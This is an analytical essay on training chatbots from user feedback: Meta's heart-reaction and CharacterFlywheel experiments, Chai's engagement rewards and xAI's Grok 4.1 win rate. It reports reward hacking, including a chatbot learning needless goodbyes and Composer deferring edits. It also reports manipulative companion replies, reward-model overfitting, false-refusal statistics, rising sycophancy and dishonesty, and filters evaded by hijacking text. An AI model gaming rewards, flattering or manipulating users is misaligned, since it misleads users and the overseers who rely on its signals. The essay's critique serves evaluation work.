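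Ending conversations early could also raise the number of hearts per reply without anyone giving more hearts. If a user gives one heart per conversation and the conversation shrinks from ten replies to eight, hearts per reply go up by 25%. Han and colleagues don't report hearts per user, so this can't be ruled out from their figures. In *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) recommend checking whether an experiment has changed how much each person uses the product. If it has, they suggest that a count per user may be the better measure.

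### How certain the gains are

Meta randomised users, but tested significance as if every prompt were an independent trial. A million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. If prompts are independent, the difference of 97 is 2.1 times its standard error of 46. Chance would then produce a gap at least this large 3.4% of the time (p = 0.034) if the two versions were equally good at earning hearts.

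The assumption is doubtful because some people give hearts freely and others never do. Twenty hearts from one enthusiast are much weaker evidence than one heart each from twenty people, and the random assignment puts all of that enthusiast's hearts in the same group. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which every user contributes the same number of observations, m:

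true variance = variance assuming independence × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between observations from the same user. If ρ is 0, the prompts are independent and the test is correct. If ρ is 1, a user's later replies add no information beyond the first.

If 1% of users give a heart to one reply in ten and everyone else gives none, that produces the overall rate of 0.1%, and ρ is about 0.1. With ten replies per user, the true variance is 1.9 times the assumed one. The p-value for the moderate version rises from 0.034 to 0.12, which most researchers would not call significant. For the aggressive version, it rises from about 0.000000004 to 0.00002, which is still highly significant.

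Han and colleagues do not report the number of users or the correlation, so nobody outside Meta can make the exact correction. The smaller gain stops being significant at the 5% level if the true variance is 17% larger than assumed, and with ten replies per user, a correlation of 0.02 is enough to make it that much larger. The 28% gain would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large as assumed.

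Errors of this size are common. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, treating correlated observations as independent gave a standard error of 0.0052 when the true value was 0.0090, so the true variance was nearly three times the estimate. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe an experiment planned for one week that needed four once they accounted for the correlation. Bakshy and Eckles, at Facebook, warned in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* (2013) that results can remain quite uncertain even with millions of subjects.

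The remedy is to add up the hearts and replies for each user, then calculate the uncertainty from the differences between users. Meta had the data to do this. The moderate version probably did receive more hearts, since a larger weight on the same reward clearly worked. But the published test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### What the 0.95 correlation means

Before training on hearts, the team checked whether P[Love] could predict how the public would react to a new model. For each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, it averaged the P[Love] scores over the same 10,000 prompts. It then compared these averages with the change in the rate of heart reactions in each version's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

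With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even the low end would help a developer rank candidate versions before users see them. Han and colleagues propose using the score to block releases that would lower the rate of heart reactions, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

But the correlation only links predicted hearts to actual hearts. It doesn't measure whether users got correct answers, or whether they were glad a month later that they had taken the chatbot's advice. It also comes from models that hadn't been trained to raise P[Love]. Once Meta trained on the score, it predicted hearts less exactly. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The score still ranked the two versions correctly, so a developer who looked only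 at P[Love] would have released the aggressive version, with its goodbyes.

More hearts could even come with lower retention. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) calls this the surrogate paradox and illustrates it with a subscription service. A change may greatly increase use among loyal customers who would have stayed anyway, but slightly reduce it among customers close to leaving. Average use and cancellations then both rise. Something similar could happen if people who use Meta AI for companionship enjoy the warmer tone while people who want quick facts tire of it. Han and colleagues did not report retention for the three versions.

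The averages could also hide targeted manipulation of the kind Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users. P[Love] takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input, which may be enough to identify a lonely or credulous user. Meta's team broke down its results by what people used the chatbot for, but not by how vulnerable they were.

### Training on richer feedback

Later projects have mostly looked for signals that carry more information than a heart. Written reactions are also far more common than hearts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, from another group at Meta, classified 26.5% of users' messages in WildChat as ones in which the user tried again and gave some feedback. Its experiments also showed that filtering this feedback for quality was essential, whereas Han and colleagues had left their feedback largely unfiltered.

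In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. They show the chatbot what the user wrote next and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original reply. If a user complains, "I said YES or NO only", the words after "YES" become less likely in this recalculation, and training makes the chatbot less likely to write them. On 14,000 WildChat conversations, this raised the AlpacaEval score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter version gained more on that test but got slightly worse at difficult prompts. The conversations were old and involved other chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show how live users would respond.

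Coding tools offer a signal that is harder to fake than a heart. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent Cloud's code-completion model on the code that developers left in place after accepting, editing or ignoring its suggestions. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Unlike a heart, which only expresses approval, a corrected line of code shows what the right answer was. To corrupt the training, a saboteur would have to leave bad code in their own project. This signal isn't available when someone comes to a chatbot for comfort, because the conversation produces no finished work.

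Better signals have not ended reward hacking. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, 2.3% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%, though the post gives no margins of error. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, came to ask fewer questions, since questions rarely earn hearts.

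The most direct challenge to training on hearts comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the company's AI characters, much of it done before Han and colleagues published. Nie and colleagues also tried a model that predicts hearts, along with models that predict thumbs and whether the user will continue, and concluded that such models are unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common. They also tended to reward the final answer but not the useful clarifying questions that came before it. Nie and colleagues dropped the heart model. They kept the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, but used them only to help rank replies when choosing examples for the chatbot to imitate. Their main reward came from trained annotators.

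## Meta's AI characters, improved over fifteen versions

Meta lets people create AI characters, give each one a personality and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Nie and colleagues built the language model behind these characters through a repeated process they call CharacterFlywheel, making fifteen versions between March 2024 and March 2025. They tested the first seven mostly inside the company, opened the product to the public in July 2024, and then released eight more to millions of users. Their stated goal was engagement, meaning how often and how much people use the characters, though they rejected heart reactions as a direct reward.

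### From one version to the next

Each cycle starts with the public's conversations with the current version. Software removes those that break safety or privacy rules. Far too many remain, so another program discards near-duplicate prompts. The team then adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the sample comes from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter, and no character supplies more than 3%.

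Annotators then read a character's description and a conversation, and pick the more engaging of two possible replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. Some conversations come from the logs, and in others the annotators chat with the character themselves.

The team trains two reward models on these choices. The first scores a single reply and guides reinforcement learning. The second picks the better of two replies, and the team uses it only to evaluate new versions. A chatbot that has learned to exploit flaws in the first model won't necessarily do well on the second.

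Training starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. Several chatbots write replies to recent prompts, and the model is trained to imitate the highest-scoring ones. A small amount of DPO fixes urgent safety and style problems, and reinforcement learning then raises the reward score. After testing, the best candidate replaces the production model, and its conversations supply data for the next cycle.

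Users' own reactions were too noisy to serve as a direct reward, so they only help to rank those examples. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could therefore predict reactions from the type of conversation, or from the user's mood earlier in the chat, instead of the quality of the latest reply. Annotators avoid both problems by comparing two replies to the same conversation, but they have to guess what would engage someone else, as InstructGPT's labellers did.

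Annotators often disagreed, but this did little harm to the reward models. The team had three annotators judge each pair in a set, and tested reward models on pairs where all three agreed. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was right 71% of the time, the same as one trained only on unanimous pairs. The model had scored 67% before this training, so the labels added only about four points in both cases.

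### Strict filters and mild provocation

Meta blocks unsafe messages during the chat and filters the logs again before sampling them, so the most hostile public conversations should not reach training. Annotators supply some adversarial material instead, in a separate task where they mildly challenge a character to see whether it keeps to its description. They mark which of two replies fail to do so, and write a better one if both fail. The team also trains on internal safety data and red-teams each new model before release.

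Meta's BlenderBot 3x team had instead kept hostile conversations so that the bot could learn safe replies to them. Relying on annotators keeps trolls from voting, as it did for Anthropic. But mild challenges mainly test whether a character stays in character, such as whether a grumpy pirate remains grumpy, and are a poor substitute for a hostile user's sustained attempts to break it.

In these sessions, a language model judged that 26.6% of version 2's replies violated the character's instructions, compared with 5.8% of version 8's. Nie and colleagues do not report a comparable rate for unsafe replies. Their appendix shows the false refusal rate on user traffic falling from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15, though their main text gives much lower figures. A model can reduce false refusals by refusing fewer requests of every kind, so without a rate for unsafe replies it is hard to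 tell how much of the fall is an improvement.

Nie and colleagues also write that their privacy checks keep identifying information out of annotation and training. However, Fortune (2025) reports that four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that unredacted personal data was more common in their Meta projects than in similar work for other companies. The report does not name CharacterFlywheel, so they may have worked on a different project.

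### Three comparisons with the previous version

Before the public launch, annotators chatted with two versions at once. At each turn they picked the better of two replies, one from each version, and the conversation continued from one of the two chosen at random. Always continuing from the preferred reply would have favored the better model, because most of the conversation would have been its own writing, which the other model would have had to continue. Random choice avoids this bias, but each conversation mixes replies from both models, so the test may understate faults that build up over many turns, such as repetition.

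The team also calculates a reward-model win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. This is quick and needs no new human judgments, but it gave higher win rates than annotators did. For versions 2 to 7, annotators preferred the new version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward-model win rate was 53.6% to 57.6%. Version 4 had the lowest win rate with annotators, at 50.2%, but nearly the highest with the reward model, at 57.4%.

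After the launch, the main check was a seven-day A/B test that typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can therefore change when the mix of users changes, so breadth and depth need to be read together. Suppose 100 users send 20 messages each, and a new version attracts ten more who send five each. Average depth falls from 20 messages to 18.6, even though none of the original users sends fewer messages.

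The table gives the results for the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins for the A/B tests.

| Version | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.7% | 52.2% | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
| 9 | 59.4% | 53.6% | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| 10 | 65.8% | 63.7% | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
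| 11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| 12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| 13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| 14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
| 15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. That is true of breadth and depth separately, but only six versions improved on both, and only four of those had statistically significant gains on both. These margins are more trustworthy than those in Meta's test of heart reactions, because the team added up each user's activity before calculating them.

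Some of the gains came from new features rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced image generation on request, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%, about as much as the whole update did. In version 10, characters began sending images without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's gain.

The model also lost some general ability. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. It scored 66.6% on a coding test, compared with the Llama model's 86.0%. It lost only about four points on a broad test of knowledge.

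### Do small wins add up?

A win rate of 52.5% is a small gain, but several in a row could add up to a large one. Annotators also compared versions 2 to 7 with GPT-4o, which makes it possible to check whether they did. The calculations below use the win rates in Nie and colleagues' paper but do not appear in it.

Against GPT-4o, version 3 won 37.4% of comparisons and version 7 won 46.2%. On the Elo scale, version 3 was 89.5 points behind GPT-4o and version 7 was 26.5 points behind, a gain of 63 points. The other way to measure the same progress is to add up the four wins over the previous version, which were 50.2%, 52.0%, 51.3% and 52.5%:

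1.4 + 13.9 + 9.0 + 17.4 = 41.7 points

If all four wins had been as large as the best one, they would have totaled about 70 points, enough for a 60% win rate over version 3. So small wins can add up to a clear improvement, but the actual total is only two thirds of the gain measured against GPT-4o.

Chance could easily explain the difference. Nie and colleagues do not say how many comparisons they collected, and even with 2,000 comparisons for each win rate, a gap of 21 points would not be unusual. The difference also depends on the starting version. Version 3 narrowly beat version 2 in a direct comparison but did slightly worse against GPT-4o. If we count from version 2 instead, the two methods give 55 and 45 points.

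Adding up wins also assumes that preferences are transitive, so if people prefer version 7 to version 6 and version 6 to version 5, they must prefer version 7 to version 5. Elo further assumes that the sizes of the leads add up. Both assumptions could fail if, for example, one version won by being warmer and the next by being briefer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns that rankings based on a single opponent can be unstable for this reason and recommends tournaments in which models face one another. That paper is about language models as judges, but human annotators could be inconsistent in the same way. A direct comparison between versions 3 and 7 would have helped check the two calculations, which predict that version 7 would win about 59% or 56% of the time.

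The A/B results are even harder to combine. Multiplying the eight changes in the table gives a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth since version 7. These totals are correct only if each test used the previous version as its baseline and every gain lasted beyond the test week. People may use a new version more at first because it is new. Meta could have measured the total directly by leaving a small group of users on version 7, but Nie and colleagues report no such group. They show that engagement grew strongly over the period, but acknowledge that the model was not the only cause.

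### How version 12 failed

Before version 12 was released on 25 November 2024, the team tested it against its predecessor. The reward model scored version 12 higher on 70.7% of user prompts, the highest figure for any version, but its win rate on internal prompts was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

The true fall in depth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.6%, so the evidence that version 12 was worse than version 11 is fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that version 12 was not the large improvement the reward model had predicted.

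Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot toward replies that scored well on user traffic but differed from the kind the reward model could judge reliably. Anthropic had seen similar overfitting in its 2022 experiments.

Other parts of the paper suggest further causes. One passage lists excessive emojis as a cause, although the appendix shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, a smaller share than in version 10's. The passage and the appendix may be based on different sets of prompts. Another passage gives version 12 as a reason for no longer using predictions of users' reactions as direct rewards, which implies that those rewards contributed to the failure.

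The team responded with a rule that a new version's reward-model win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They also treat a large gap between the win rates on user and internal prompts as a warning sign. The team's own results give the 65% limit little support. Three versions exceeded it on user prompts, so applying it strictly would have blocked version 12, which was a small loss, but also versions 11 and 14, which brought large gains and were among the most successful of all. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 obeyed the rule, but version 14's win rate was 68.1%. Elsewhere in the paper the limit is 70%, which does separate version 12 from the rest, but it is easy to choose a limit that fits one failure after seeing the results.

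The gap between the two win rates is a more convincing signal. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. The internal win rate is also informative by itself. It was lowest for versions 8, 12 and 15, the only three without a statistically significant gain in breadth. With only eight versions and so many measures to search through, this pattern could be a coincidence. But there is good reason to expect it, since a real improvement should carry over to other kinds of conversation.

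Version 13 did much better, with 19.4% more depth, but its success doesn't validate the rule either. The team had also changed the instructions for annotators and the mix of training data, so any of these changes could have helped.

Starting each version from the original Llama model may have made the recovery easier. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of training on a public benchmark and found that restarting from the base model was robust, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overfitting. It also found that overfitting tended to decrease in later rounds as the reward models improved. Meta's most obvious case of overfitting came in its twelfth version, so developers can't count on the problem decreasing over time.

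### Why the data had to be fresh

Reward models went out of date within weeks. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the pairs from logged conversations in that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% in the next three batches, the last from December. On conversations that annotators had held themselves, its accuracy fell from 61% to 50% to 51%, roughly chance. A reward model trained on all the data up to December scored 74% on logged conversations and 67% on annotators' own in that month's batch, and remained accurate on older batches.

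Nie and colleagues kept their annotation guidelines largely the same, so the conversations had probably changed more than the standard for judging them. New chatbots make new kinds of mistakes, and a reward model cannot be relied on to detect kinds that were absent from its training data.

The chatbot also benefited from training on recent prompts. In reinforcement learning, it receives a fixed conversation and writes only the last reply, so the earlier replies come from whichever model was in use at the time. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic ("near-policy" data) and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second.

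This is stronger evidence for fresh data than Anthropic's comparison, where the newer data came partly from rejection sampling. But recent traffic also reflects what people currently want to talk about, and the experiment doesn't separate that advantage from the benefit of training on conversations the model itself took part in.

The chatbot can also pick up bad habits from those conversations. The team removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying its earlier replies in the prompts. Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

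The team wanted the chatbot to practise on difficult prompts, so at first they chose those where its replies had low average scores. This selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because the reward model gave lower scores to long conversations in general. The team then switched to prompts where the scores of several replies varied widely.

### Engagement and welfare

Every A/B test in the paper measures whether people use the characters more. People may do so because the characters are better company or because it is hard to stop, and the measures of breadth and depth can't distinguish between these reasons.

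Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, had made engagement its explicit goal three years earlier. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained on what users did after each reply. The chatbot wrote four replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest. For 30 days, Chai compared the same chatbot with each of three such reward models and without one.

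| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most brought back the fewest users. Conversation length therefore doesn't reliably predict whether people will return, let alone show whether the conversations did them any good. Length also depends on things unrelated to what the chatbot writes. For example, delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. The paper still has placeholders for a few of its results, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

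People may also keep talking because something has annoyed them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative replies to users who were saying goodbye, which increased engagement afterward by up to 14 times. Hints that the user would miss something kept people talking out of curiosity, while needy or controlling messages made people angry enough to answer back. Many others stayed out of politeness. Meta's measure of depth would count all these extra messages as progress. Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when it was trained on hearts, whereas training on engagement rewards a chatbot for keeping users from leaving.

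Nie and colleagues don't show that Meta's characters learned to manipulate people at the end of a chat. Some of the gains probably came from changes that users would welcome, such as fewer lectures and fewer needless refusals. Using annotators' choices as the main reward may also have helped prevent such manipulation, because an annotator has no reason to keep chatting with a clingy character. Nie and colleagues say the product serves entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they don't report any measure of well-being.

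Journalists have found signs that the pursuit of engagement affected other decisions about Meta's chatbots. A Reuters investigation republished in Dawn, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), reported that an internal document allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to produce false medical information. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement (RNZ, 2025). In meetings in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously.

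Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the examples in the document were wrong and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them. The reports concern written rules and don't show that CharacterFlywheel's training produced such conversations. They are still relevant to its safeguards, because a safety filter can only enforce the rules the company gives it.

Meta has also looked for ways other than better replies to bring users back. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes a project to have custom characters write to people first, following up on earlier conversations. According to guidelines that Business Insider had seen, this would provide value for users and improve "re-engagement and user retention". Such messages could increase breadth even if the conversations stayed the same.

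The sharpest criticism came from Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families. It found that Meta AI and its companions regularly failed teenagers who needed help, dismissing requests for support while joining in planning dangerous activities.

Meta has responded by restricting what teenagers can do. Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to block individual characters or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see which topics their children discussed. They said the company did not aim to replace human interaction. Teenagers could already use only a limited set of characters, on subjects such as education and sports, and Meta had designed these to avoid harmful discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In January 2026, the company said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters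 worldwide until a new version was ready, though they could still use the Meta AI assistant. These restrictions do not apply to adults. Meta's rules still allowed romantic role-play with adults when Reuters published its investigation.

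## Grok 4.1 and the meaning of a 64.78% win rate

On 17 November 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1, a new version of the chatbot available on grok.com, in mobile apps and on X, formerly Twitter. The company renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI reported its test on the public as a single figure, a win rate of 64.78% over the previous version, whereas Meta's researchers had given separate results for each version of their character model.

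xAI's release announcement, *Grok 4.1* (2025), describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November, in which the company sent a growing share of users' traffic to early builds of the model. During the rollout, it ran "continuous blind pairwise evaluations on live traffic", and Grok 4.1 beat the previous production model in 64.78% of them.

xAI does not say how many comparisons it made, how it chose the prompts, or what it did with ties. It tested more than one build and does not say which of them the figure describes, or whether they matched the released model. Grok 4.1 also comes in two forms, one that reasons before answering and one that answers at once, and the figure could refer to either or both. Even the opponent has no name. Elsewhere in the announcement, xAI compares Grok 4.1's factual errors with those of Grok 4 Fast, while its safety figures use Grok 4 as the baseline.

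### Who did the choosing

The most important missing detail is who judged the answers. xAI wrote only that Grok 4.1 "is preferred", without saying by whom, and used the phrase "human preference" only for results from LMArena, a public voting site. Yet TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* (2025) reported that users had favoured the new model about two times in three, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* also reported that users chose it.

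xAI's description fits two different tests. In one, a user sees two unlabelled answers and picks the better one. In the other, the user sees only one answer, the company generates a second, and a language model chooses between them. The second test is cheaper and covers people who never vote. It is also "blind" as long as nobody tells the judging model which model wrote which answer.

This matters because xAI also used language models to train Grok 4.1, with advanced reasoning models serving as reward models to improve its style, personality and helpfulness. If the same model or a closely related one then judged the live comparisons, training had already pushed Grok 4.1 toward answers that the judge would favor. The win rate would show that training had produced the answers it was designed to reward, but it would be weak evidence of what users prefer. For example, Meta's reward model strongly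 favored version 12 of the company's characters, but users did not chat more with that version.

This doesn't show that xAI used a model as the judge. xAI names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge for EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence with 45 role-play scenarios, but doesn't identify the judge for the live test. If users chose the responses they preferred, the figure is much better evidence of what they liked. A developer who does use a model can reduce the problem by using one that wasn't involved in training, ideally from another company, and by comparing a sample of its judgments with people's.

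### How precise the figure is

A win rate of 64.78% corresponds to a lead of about 106 Elo points. The two decimal places suggest a very large test, but 103 wins out of 159 comparisons would also round to 64.78%. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons | 95% margin, in percentage points |
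|---|---|
| 159 | ±7.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 |
| 88 million | ±0.01 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the true lead could plausibly be between 84 and 129 Elo points. Even with only 159 comparisons, chance alone would very rarely put an equally good model this far above 50%. So Grok 4.1 probably won more often than it lost under whatever conditions xAI set. Those conditions are a larger source of uncertainty, and the margin of error does not cover them.

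Testing several builds adds one such uncertainty. If a company tests five equally good builds with 1,000 comparisons each and quotes the best result, that result will be about 1.8 points too high on average, because the company has picked the luckiest build. Testing the chosen build again on new prompts removes this bias. xAI may have retested its chosen build, or may have averaged the results of all its builds.

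The mix of prompts can matter more. As an invented illustration, suppose casual chats make up 80% of traffic and hard questions the other 20%. A model that wins 70% of the casual chats but only 44% of the hard questions has an overall win rate of

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 44% = 64.8%

This model is worse than its predecessor at hard questions, but the overall win rate doesn't show this. The win rate also depends on which chats the developer samples, even when the two models stay the same. If the developer discards half of the casual chats because they are short or repetitive, the win rate falls to 61.3%. If the developer samples equal numbers of each kind, it is 57%, equivalent to a lead of 49 Elo points. A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting the win rate for each kind of prompt, along with that kind's share of traffic.

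### Order, length and ties

People and models may favour an answer because of where it appears. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests in its Decision Index whether a model's decision stays the same when the options move or their wording changes. Suppose a judge picks the first answer, whatever it contains, in a fifth of comparisons. If the new model always comes first, a true win rate of 56% will be measured as 64.8%.

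The usual remedy is to randomise the order, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 to judge their models. This stops the order from favouring either side, but the careless choices still pull the result toward 50%. With the same judge and a random order, a measured win rate of 64.8% would mean a true rate of 68.5%. A developer using a model as the judge can also show it each pair in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

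Length and style are harder to deal with, because they can be part of what makes an answer good. One of the sample prompts in xAI's announcement is "I miss my cat so much it hurts". Grok 4.1's reply is more than twice as long as the old model's and much more vivid. It also assures the user that the cat had a good life "and they knew it", which a chatbot can't know. The user hadn't said that the cat was dead, though both models assumed so. Many people would still prefer the new reply, and a win rate can't show whether they liked its warmth, its length or its false confidence.

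Longer answers don't always win. Grok 4.1's sample answer about places to visit in San Francisco is somewhat shorter than its predecessor's. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to those of the much newer GPT-4o. The researchers looked at 60 replies on which the two models received different scores and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging, which they consider a plausible explanation for the preference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* presents shorter answers with less formatting as an improvement.

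A developer can publish the average length of each model's answers and give a separate win rate for pairs of similar length. It can also specify the judging criteria. Rafailov and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for GPT-4 to judge summaries, and listed concision as a mark of a good summary only in the second. Comparing the results shows how much they depend on whether the judge is instructed to value concision.

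The same judgments can produce different win rates, depending on how ties are counted. When Pang and colleagues let crowdworkers call a tie, about a third of the comparisons were ties. If Grok 4.1 won 434 of 1,000 comparisons, lost 236 and tied 330, its win rate would be 64.78% with ties excluded and 43.4% with ties included in the total.

| Treatment of ties | Figure |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 64.78% |
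| Count each as half a win | 59.9% |
| Count them as wins ("win or tie") | 76.4% |
| Count them as failures to win | 43.4% |

Leaving out ties gives a lead of 106 Elo points, while counting them as half-wins gives 70. Companies do publish the more flattering kind of figure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83% against human professionals on GDPval, a test of office work, but *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* notes that this is a "win or tie rate".

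A judge given a tie option may not use it. In *AHP-Powered LLM Reasoning for Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Open-Ended Responses* (2024), GPT-4 rarely rated two answers as almost the same, although many in the dataset were at the same level. Rafailov and colleagues made GPT-4 choose A or B, which turns a tie into a roughly random choice. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate whichever figure they need.

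### Who votes, and on which prompts

If Grok's users did the voting, some of them probably voted many times. That would make the figure less certain, as repeated hearts from the same user did in Meta's test. For example, if there were 100,000 votes, 100 from each user, and the correlation between one user's votes was 0.1, Deng and colleagues' correction would widen the margin of error from 0.3 percentage points to about 1. Developers should therefore report the number of voters as well as the number of votes.

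Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports a blind test of three OpenAI models in which more than 2,000 people made nearly 2,900 comparisons. Each person made fewer than 1.5 comparisons on average, so heavy voters can't have had much influence. Participants were also recruited to represent the population of the United Kingdom and the United States, whereas votes on live traffic come only from users who choose to vote.

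Regular users may also prefer an answer because its style is new to them. Hiding the models' names does not fully prevent this, since people learn a chatbot's style. In another of xAI's examples, the old Grok fills a short post with emojis and hashtags, while the new one writes mostly in terse single lines, so a Grok user could guess which is which. A developer can test whether the appeal wears off by repeating the comparison with the same people some weeks later. Comparing xAI's first week with its second would be less informative, because the builds may have changed and the model was reaching more users.

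Hostile users who ask for something dangerous may vote for the model that complies, even though a refusal is usually the better answer. If a tenth of the votes came from such users, and Grok 4.1 won 80% of those votes because it refused less often, its overall win rate of 64.8% would mean a win rate of 63.1% among everyone else.

Grok 4.1 may well have been more compliant than its predecessor. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that in a later automated audit by xAI, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 33% of chat scenarios, compared with 19% for Grok 4. These scenarios put pressure on the model, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, but they suggest that a hostile voter would have preferred Grok 4.1.

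Some hostile prompts probably never reached the comparison. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters that reject some requests, including those about chemical and biological weapons, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. xAI trained the filters on synthetic data and data from the live product, and had Grok disguise requests as attackers would. In testing, the biology filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted knowledge, and 20% when the prompt also contained text meant to hijack the system. xAI does not say whether it removed other kinds of abuse from the comparison, so some may have remained.

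A win rate calculated without hostile prompts doesn't measure how the model treats hostile users, but including those prompts may reward the wrong behaviour. Developers therefore usually need both a win rate on ordinary prompts and a separate test in which judges apply the company's safety policy to hostile ones.

### The rise in sycophancy and dishonesty

The model card that accompanied the release gives some idea of what the win rate leaves out.

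| Rate in xAI's tests (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning | Grok 4.1, immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty | 43% | 49% | 46% |

In the sycophancy test, which Anthropic developed, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees. For example, the user asks which element completes sodium bicarbonate and says it might be nitrogen. The dishonesty test, MASK, compares what a model says in a situation where lying would serve some purpose with what it says when asked separately what it believes. The first answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently.

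xAI writes that training Grok 4.1 to be honest and less sycophantic reduced both problems. That can be true even though the rates are higher than Grok 4's, if they would have been higher still without this training. The rise in dishonesty is modest. MASK has 1,000 questions, so a difference of three points could easily be chance, though one of six points is less likely to be. The reasoning version also came close to a limit that xAI had set for itself. The company's risk framework used a dishonesty rate of 50% as its threshold, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

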